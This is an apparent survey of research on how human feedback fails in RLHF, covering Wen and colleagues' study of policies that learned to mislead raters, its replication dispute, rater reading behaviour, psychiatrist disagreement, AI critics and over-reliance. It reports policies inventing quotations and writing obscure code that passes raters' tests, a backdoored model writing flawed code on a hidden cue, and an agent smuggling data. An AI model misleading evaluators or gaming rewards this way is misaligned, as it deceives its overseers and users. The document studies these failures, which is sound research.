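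An answer can earn a high proxy reward without being right, as the confident Zuma reply did. The failure is often easy to spot. For example, one summarization model was trained on a score for sharing words with a reference summary, and it produced barely readable text.

The failure is much harder to notice if the proxy reward and the human reward both rise while R* does not change. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". The name distinguishes it from earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately instructed or trained models to deceive.

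### Stories and programs

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, mostly around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

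The starting policies were small open models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers trained them against three different proxy rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for questions.** This reward model learned from about 8,500 judgements of answers and arguments, which people had made without a time limit for an earlier experiment on AI debate.
- **General reward for questions.** This one learned from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one.
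- **Reward for programs.** Too few human judgements of programs were available to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

The team hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork to judge the answers to questions. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. It kept 35 after a trial in which it dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. It hired another 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, to judge the programs, and kept 10. Raters had three minutes for a question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

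For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had raters judge the outputs of both the starting policy and the trained one. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which policy produced the output. Raters rated their confidence from 0% to 100% on a five-step scale that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

### More approval, nearly all of it for wrong outputs

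The table gives the results before and after training. The error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudged. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both policies got wrong.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
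| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The increases in the false positive rate, from 18 to 24 points, are also too large to be noise, since each rate is based on roughly 100 questions and has a standard error of about 5 points.

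Raters err by approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one, so the share of outputs that are both right and approved equals (approval + correctness − error) / 2. Under the general reward, this share changed by (9.4 − 1.8 − 7.4) / 2, or 0.1 points, so practically the whole rise in approval came from wrong answers. The same is true for programs if their correctness stayed level. Under the task-specific reward, on the same assumption, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right ones fell by about 5.

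After the model was trained, more raters also declared its wrong answers to questions correct with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mostly in wrong approvals made with 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that bugs in solutions to hard problems are easy to miss.

The error rate rose for most individual raters, so a few gullible ones do not explain the averages. It rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% on programs, though the programming result is the least certain, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. Raters also did not put less effort into the trained policies' outputs. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases. On programs they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

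### What the policies learned to do

The question-answering policies invented evidence both before and after training, but the starting policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the starting policy argued vaguely for the wrong option. The trained policy argued for the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained policies also chose real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even a rater who looks them up.

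Before training, the policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which raters caught easily. After training, its wrong arguments were also more consistent, and their remaining faults were subtler, such as a false claim about cause and effect.

When the task was programming, wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a rater tried, while those from the trained policy could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even though training had never used those tests. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, yet the rater rejected the better program and accepted the worse one. The better program had a separate helper function where the mistake was easy to find. The worse one had nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the rater resorted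 to writing tests.

After training, wrong programs contained fewer helper functions and had more complex control flow. They also had fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, a rater immediately saw this kind of mistake in the starting policy's program. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five of the rater's tests.

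As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on R* and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the proxy rewards. Flaws in the proxy rewards, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, therefore seem to make outputs misleading. The question-answering policy trained on R* was often unconvincing even when it was right, because it had not been rewarded for explaining its answers well.

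They also tried to catch the misleading programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers had used one to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when given a hidden cue, and it scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained policy. A developer's own spot checks may also fail, because the developer has limited time too.

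### Where the time limit applied

The three- and ten-minute limits applied only when people evaluated the finished policies, so the experiment does not test how hurried raters affect training. The judgements behind the task-specific reward came from people with no time limit. Chatbot Arena users set their own pace. Wen and colleagues think they often spend only about a minute, but nobody controlled or varied the time. The reward for programs involved no human labels.

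The programming result comes closest to following from the experiment's design. The researchers saw that raters write simple tests, rewarded the policy for passing simple tests, and found that its wrong programs then passed the raters' simple tests. Across programs, the raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward and only 0.49 with correctness, while different raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other. The reward was therefore a good substitute for a rater with ten minutes. But the experiment doesn't show what the policy would have learned from such raters' labels, which might have penalised code that is hard to read.

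To isolate the effect of time on training, researchers would need a different experiment, one that gives the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one hurried and one not. They would then train a reward model and a policy on each group's labels and check both policies against the known answers. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit at the evaluation stage either. A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, and at an ordinary pace of about 250 words a minute, a person reads about a fifth of it in three minutes. Raters with half an hour might have caught most of the invented quotations.

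There is still good reason to expect hurried labels to distort a reward. In the Ramaphosa example, which uses invented scores, the correct answer wins 73.1% of comparisons when raters have time to look up the president. When they don't, they cannot tell which answer is true, so only the wrong answer's 2-point bonus for sounding sure affects their choice, and the correct answer wins just 11.9%. If raters check the facts in less than 62% of comparisons, lack of time causes a systematic error, because the labels as a whole favour the wrong answer.

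### A failed replication

The International Conference on Learning Representations published the study in 2025, and its 2026 blog-post track carried a critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The three had meant to build on the study and first reran its code on the passage questions with the general reward. As in the original, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

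The reason was in the code, which cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. They scored an answer from the question, the two options and the argument, so they had almost nothing except how convincing the argument sounded to base the score on. The original paper mentioned neither restriction.

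Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can take longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The critique's results don't fully support its summary, which attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing text. When the researchers kept the new model and prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall, and they counted this as the pattern having disappeared. By that test, the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove the pattern even without the text. The test also requires accuracy to fall, whereas the original claim required only that accuracy not rise along with approval.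 A policy that stays near 50% accuracy while its arguments improve could still mislead people.

Only a study with raters could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. Their corrected policy is right far more often, but it may also be more persuasive in the 28% of cases where it is wrong. They also say that the original policy could not have learned to be right with so little text, but Wen and colleagues report that correctness improved when they trained on R*. Either the policy learned from hints in the short extracts and the wording of the options, or that run differed in some other way.

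The critique weakens the programming experiment less. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues printed with one version of their post, Wen and colleagues defend the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They argue that real raters can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the passage imitates the supervision developers can realistically provide. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. The first argument has some merit, but the people who supplied the task-specific judgements had help that the reward model lacked. They couldn't read the whole story either, but in that debate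 experiment they had a tool that marked whether each quotation was genuine. A reward model without such help can't penalize invented quotations, and the policy did invent them.

Both sides accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and Chandna and colleagues point out that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Their critique undermines the claim that an ordinary RLHF project would produce an effect of this size, but not the measurements of the raters. The raters had the whole passage in front of them and a financial reason to be right, yet in three minutes they approved 70% of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned to argue well, up from 47%. Optimizing a reward that was assigned without checking the facts made the outputs harder for people to judge quickly.

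Because of the size of the models tested, the result may not hold for stronger ones. A stronger policy can more often raise its reward by getting the answer right, as the corrected experiment suggests, but it may also argue more convincingly when it is wrong.

### How raters read the answers they compare

Raters may miss things even when the answers are short. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what people read while they made preference judgements. They recruited 300 native English speakers online to judge 1,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred until raters moved the mouse over it, and the computer logged where the mouse rested and for how long.

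Raters often made up their minds before reaching the end. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a reply but skipped more as it went on, especially in the reply they then rejected. They skipped about 40% more words in that reply than in the one they chose. Overall, their eyes rested on 55% of the words, but some of this skipping is normal, because people usually glide over words like "a" and "the". Stopping early can also be sensible, as when a reply is plainly bad from its first line.

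In 54% of trials, raters reread something. Most often they went back to the reply they ended up choosing (38% of trials), and less often to the prompt (26%) or the rejected reply (25%). De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters do this to confirm their choice rather than to check that the other reply was worse. If so, rereading gives them a second chance to find an error in the reply they prefer, but not to notice a strength near the end of the one they reject.

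Agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.25, and the new raters matched Anthropic's original labels 59% of the time. Raters who reread text were more likely to agree with their colleagues. Those who switched back and forth between the two replies were more likely to disagree, as were those who read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word among disagreeing pairs of raters, 315 among agreeing ones). Slow reading is probably a sign of a close call rather than a cause of disagreement, so a vendor who used time spent as a measure of quality would tend to favour raters who happened to get easy comparisons.

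Raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words (58%) as those who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming need not harm the labels. But two raters who both stop halfway can agree on a reply whose last paragraph is false, and the replies came with no known correct answers, so the study cannot show whether skimmers chose well.

Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than normal reading, and some participants in a pilot complained about it, so raters may skip more in this set-up than they would on an ordinary screen. They received a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, which gave them little reason to take longer. At the recorded speeds, two replies of average length, about 270 words in total, took roughly a minute and a half to read.

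Raters who stop reading early also create a mismatch in training. The reward model processes each whole reply, while the label may reflect only the part the rater read. The policy will then lose little reward for a mistake near the end of a long answer, even if every rater would have objected to the same mistake in the first line. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the replies, which would at least show developers which raters had read them.

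## Two attempts to raise rater capacity: clinical experts and AI-written critiques

Comprehension questions can show whether a rater has read an answer, but not whether the rater knows enough to judge it. Developers have tried to supply the missing knowledge by hiring specialists and by giving ordinary raters an AI assistant.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Mental health seems well suited to specialist raters, because people in distress turn to chatbots and a bad answer can do serious harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 answers, 90 from each of GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves to cover ten kinds of risk, from encouraging suicide to colluding with delusions.

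The psychiatrists had 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience. They spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice examples. Then they worked alone, without knowing which model had written which answer. Each gave every answer eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using written descriptions of each level.

To measure reliability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which splits the variance of the scores into parts:

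ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(answers) comes from differences between answers that the raters agree on. V(raters) comes from some raters being consistently stricter than others. V(rest) is everything else, including slips and one rater's particular reaction to one answer. An ICC of 1 would mean that a score depends only on the answer, and an ICC of 0 would mean that the answer makes no difference to the score. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

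| Criterion | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
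| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists also made fewer than eight separate judgements across the eight criteria. Their scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so they seem to have based both on one overall impression of risk.

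### What 0.087 means for one label

The boundaries criterion covers whether an answer is clear about what an AI can't do and when the user should see a professional. Only 8.7% of the variance in these scores comes from differences between the answers. If one psychiatrist, picked at random, scores an answer one point above average, the best estimate is that the answer is 0.087 points better than average. The rest of the point reflects who did the scoring, or chance. Averaging the scores of about 32 such psychiatrists would raise the ICC to 0.75, which the same rule of thumb counts as excellent.

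Much of the problem is that the psychiatrists differ in strictness. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. The published means and score distributions suggest that constant gaps between the three raters account for about two thirds of the variance on this criterion. Those gaps would cancel out if the psychiatrists compared answers in pairs, but the ICC would then be between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor. C would also contribute little, since C gave both answers a 2 in about 85% of random pairs.

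Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. A constant gap between raters' scores alone can push alpha below zero, so C did not necessarily rank the answers in the opposite order to A. The positive ICC suggests that the three raters ranked the answers in weakly similar ways.

A project that collects one numerical score per answer has no such protection. If rater C replaced rater A, the average boundaries score would fall by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, even if the answers stayed the same. Agreement measured on one model's answers also may not hold for the next model's. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4.

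### Why they disagreed most about suicide

The same measure of spread, averaged over all the criteria, was 0.60 points for answers to people with suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The spread for hallucinations was also 0.60, marginally above suicide, although the paper's summary puts suicide and self-harm first. The six answers with the widest spread all concerned suicide or self-harm. Because there were so few answers for each kind of risk, the gap between suicide and ADHD is uncertain and could be as small as 0.02 points or as large as 0.26.

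Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists after the scoring, and attribute the pattern to different tolerances for risk and different views on how directive an AI should be. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. C cared about the user's cultural background, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. A short reply that gives the number of a crisis line and little else would satisfy A but not B, and a model is presumably most likely to give such a reply when the danger seems greatest.

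The psychiatrists also lacked information they would have had in a clinic. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and may imagine different people. None of the psychiatrists could see whether the person later sought help. Even clinicians who know the patient predict suicide only slightly better than chance, according to a 2016 meta-analysis the researchers cite.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to different schools of practice rather than error, and argue that more discussion could settle it only if somebody gave up a defensible clinical philosophy. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where C described a rule and the scores fit it, but thinner elsewhere. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, nobody can tell whether the outlook reflects a school or a personal habit. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so some of the disagreement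 may be inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own scoring. In the interviews, the raters may also have given reasons that they did not have in mind while scoring.

Part of the dispute over boundaries seems to come from a fault in the rubric. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A score of 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer with no disclaimer that stays within bounds and recommends professional help fits neither description. A was satisfied if an answer recommended help and did not claim to be therapy, while C marked it down for the missing disclaimer. If the rubric had split the item in two, they could have agreed on what the answer contained and disagreed only about whether it needed more.

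The harm scores are also open to doubt, because a 5 in Jafari and colleagues' rubric means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest scores, so unless C used the scale backwards, the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries saw the least danger in the answers. Jafari and colleagues take the scores to mean that C saw the most.

### What averaging produces

If psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the mean is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, but neither psychiatrist judged the answer that way.

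C's average score for the 28 answers not given a 2 was about 3.6. If these were the ones with an explicit reminder, meeting C's standard adds 1.6 points to one of the three scores, and therefore about half a point to the mean. A policy trained on the mean would learn to include the reminder whenever doing so lowered the mean by less than half a point in other ways. Nobody would have chosen this threshold, which would depend on how many people like C the project happened to hire.

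Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, and that developers keep each outlook's labels separate. Developers would then have to decide openly which standard to train on, at least for criteria as contested as boundaries.

### Expert answers that turned out to be wrong

Physics offers a cleaner test of expertise because its problems usually have right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems, marking their answers against those of the specialists who supplied the problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

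Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists who ran the project, on testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model at first scored in the high eighties, in per cent. When the researchers looked into its apparent mistakes, its replies still contradicted the specialists. The specialists rechecked their calculations and in several cases found subtle errors. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, so about five answers first marked wrong were later marked right. Some of that change may have come from more flexible marking, since Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that left conventions open and accepted more than one answer to them. Because the review concentrated on answers marked wrong, it could easily have missed an error that a specialist and the model had both made.

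*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults on a larger scale, found when physicists audited six existing tests. On three tests drawn from published exercises, the physicists examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had supposedly failed at every attempt. Four of these failures were the model's fault, and the other 148 were caused by errors in the question, the reference answer or the grading program. The physicists also reviewed 50 condensed matter questions that specialists had written from scratch, and had to repair 29.

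These answer keys were used for testing, but a reward based on them would have penalised correct answers. The errors could at least be corrected, because a physicist who sees a mistake in a calculation will change the answer, whereas C would have no reason to change a rating of 2 after seeing A's 4.

### Critiques written by a model

Specialists are expensive and can miss things too, so OpenAI tried showing its raters critiques written by a model. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could see these critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended the idea to computer programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors.

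A critic trained on raters' preferences could learn to sound perceptive instead of finding faults. To prevent this, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors, who already knew what a good critique should mention, then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the rest of the training was standard RLHF.

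The contractors came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training labels and had a median of five years' experience with Python. When they reviewed code alone, they took a median of about fifty minutes per example, five times the time limit that Wen and colleagues set for programs. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, which extra time would not have filled, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

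The researchers also compared contractors, the critic and the two together on bugs that had occurred naturally:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the team | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The way the teams worked helps explain these results. Each contractor received a form already filled in with the critic's comments, and contractors kept or deleted those comments more often than they added their own. They therefore removed some of the critic's false alarms but found few problems it had missed.

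OpenAI then ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases gave it a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed problems that the critic had invented. In a separate account for OpenAI, McAleese and Trębacz write that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems, and that some tasks are so complex that even an expert with a model's help may not judge them correctly.

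Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues did not train one policy on assisted labels and another on unassisted ones, which is the test that matters most for the reward. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### When the assistant is wrong

Google DeepMind examined that risk in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters checked the facts in 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7% of them, judged against labels from high-quality raters. Paid online raters without help were right on 75.1%.

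On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote of human raters was 71.3% accurate. Sending only those sentences to people and using the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help raters with the hard sentences. They gave separate groups different parts of its output, such as search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, a verdict or a confidence score. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other version produced a significant gain.

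The explanation is that the effect of the help depended on whether the AI's verdict on a sentence was right. With quotations alone, raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference within the noise. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84–86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Since their overall accuracy hardly changed, they must have been right on only about half of those sentences. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. It occurred even though raters were warned in the instructions that the AI could be mistaken.

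Raters who have all seen the same wrong verdict tend to make the same mistake. Over-reliance can therefore turn scattered errors into systematic ones even when overall accuracy stays the same, and agreement between raters may rise.

Showing raters the AI's verdict helps most on sentences where the AI is nearly always right, but a developer can use the verdict on those sentences without a rater. Raters are most useful where the AI's confidence is low, which is also where its verdict misleads them most often.

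*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports mixed results from giving people AI help on 122 items about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made participants 17.4 percentage points more accurate when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. On items the model had got right, participants were 25 points less accurate with help that broke the question into smaller tasks than with the two-answer display.

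*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes how breaking a question down this way can mislead raters. On one item, three unaided raters all chose the correct option in 27 to 80 seconds. Three others, who answered a series of smaller questions with the AI's suggestions beside them, took 57 to 347 seconds and all chose the wrong option. The extra time and steps had given them more opportunities to accept a bad suggestion. The researchers picked this item because the effect was unusually large, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

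They also found a case that looked like over-reliance only because the reference label was wrong. Raters had followed the AI in calling an agent's behaviour suspicious, which contradicted the label. The transcript showed the agent smuggling out data, as the AI had described. The label seems to have recorded only whether the agent's side task succeeded. Studies of over-reliance need correct labels to tell when raters are wrong to follow the AI.

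Results were better in legal review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking the requirements for rulings against defendants who never responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of the assistant's mistakes and over-relied on it in only a few cases per requirement.

### Missing knowledge, missed details and differing standards

Specialists help when a rater lacks knowledge and the question has a right answer. They would probably have caught some of the library bugs that OpenAI's contractors missed. Developers who rely on specialists still need to find their mistakes, and can now do so by checking where a strong model disagrees with them. The psychiatrists, by contrast, knew their field but held different standards and had no outcomes to check those standards against. Hiring more psychiatrists would only give a more precise estimate of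 their average standard.

An assistant is most useful when a rater could recognise a fault but would not have found it alone. A rater can check a quotation from a web page or a pointer to a line of code, but has to take a bare verdict on trust. A rater who lacks the knowledge to check a critique may have to take that on trust too. An assistant can't decide between A's standard and C's either, though it might hide the difference if every rater used the same assistant.

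DeepMind's later results complicate the case for assistance. When the researchers retested the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. The rise in unaided accuracy also weakens an earlier result, in which raters with quotations had raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because those raters could have taken part in previous rounds, while the unaided raters in the comparison came from the first round.

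Jain and colleagues attribute the later improvement to practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, label quality differed between the first and last rounds, even though the task and recruitment pool stayed the same. The researchers could measure the change because they kept the same sentences and reference labels.

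## The same rater asked twice: inconsistency in two preference datasets

Like the three psychiatrists, raters in most preference datasets judge each item only once. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same item twice. They concluded that some ratings may not record a preference at all.

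### Answers without opinions behind them

The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same policy questions at different times, many of their later answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He called such answers non-attitudes, because the respondents had no opinion on the question but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

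The psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one from whatever they notice at the time. They choose differently when told a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score, so RLHF projects that collect choices may get different results from those that collect scores.

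Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds and propose a different treatment for each:

- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference. Developers should drop the rating or give it less weight.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a judgement on the spot, and it changes with wording or context. Developers should ask more carefully.
- **Measurement artifact:** the rater misread the answer, the task or the scale. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
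- **Genuine preference:** the rater holds a real view, even if it is not fully settled. Developers can train on it.

The first two kinds can cause different errors in the reward. A rater who has no opinion and answers at random adds random error, while a constructed preference can produce systematic error if the wording or layout draws every rater's attention to the same feature.

### How the researchers found similar pairs

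One of the two datasets was PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models about subjects the participants chose. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" (1) to "Perfect" (100), without seeing the number.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States scored 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Because they rated users' requests rather than models' answers, their scores are more relevant to what a model should refuse than to which of two answers is better.

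Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated by comparing software-generated lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. They set the cutoff at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, which contains no exact repeats. They counted two scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's own score differences. If such differences followed a bell curve around zero, about 32% would exceed one standard deviation however consistent the raters were.

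By this rule, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) conflicted. The median share of conflicting pairs per rater was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, and the researchers concluded that inconsistency is routine for a typical rater.

Many of the conflicts may be reasonable, though. Of the 136 in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the others, the answers differed at least slightly, which could justify different scores. In about 106 of the 240 conflicts in PluriHarms, one request was worse than the other by the researchers' criteria, and the rater scored it higher.

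The medians are even less informative, because they seem to come from much larger pools of pairs. Only 103 PRISM raters, about a quarter of those with a similar pair, had any conflict among the 683 pairs, so the median rater's rate there would be zero. An appendix counts 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same cutoff, or about 31 per rater. A rater who scored four answers to each of six opening prompts would produce 36 pairs with identical prompts, so the larger pool is probably mostly different models' answers to the same prompt, which Kirk and colleagues had asked raters to tell apart. The PluriHarms median also fits a looser cutoff. At 0.6 each rater has 30 pairs, and 11 out of 30 is 36.7%, whereas at 0.7 each has only about seven.

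### Forty-four identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. That left 44 pairs, whose two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They classified each pair by hand, considering what the conversation was about, how good the answer was and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

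| Category | Pairs | Mean gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A model merely repeated the user's words and got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person and got 63 and 85 |

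The percentages are shares of the pairs that the researchers selected because the scores disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that the results can't show how common non-attitudes are, since that would also require counting the identical repeats that raters scored alike. The set is also so small that one rater can strongly affect the percentages, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

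Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of those over subjective or value-laden content. They take this pattern as support for their categories. But they had classified a conflict as a non-attitude largely because they could think of no preference anyone might have about the exchange. The scores alone wouldn't show whether a conflict was a non-attitude, and the researchers concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

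It is also unclear whether these raters were asked twice. From the second turn of a PRISM conversation onwards, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, so some of the repeats may be identical answers that a person scored on the same screen. Even where the scores came at different times, the gap was usually short, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

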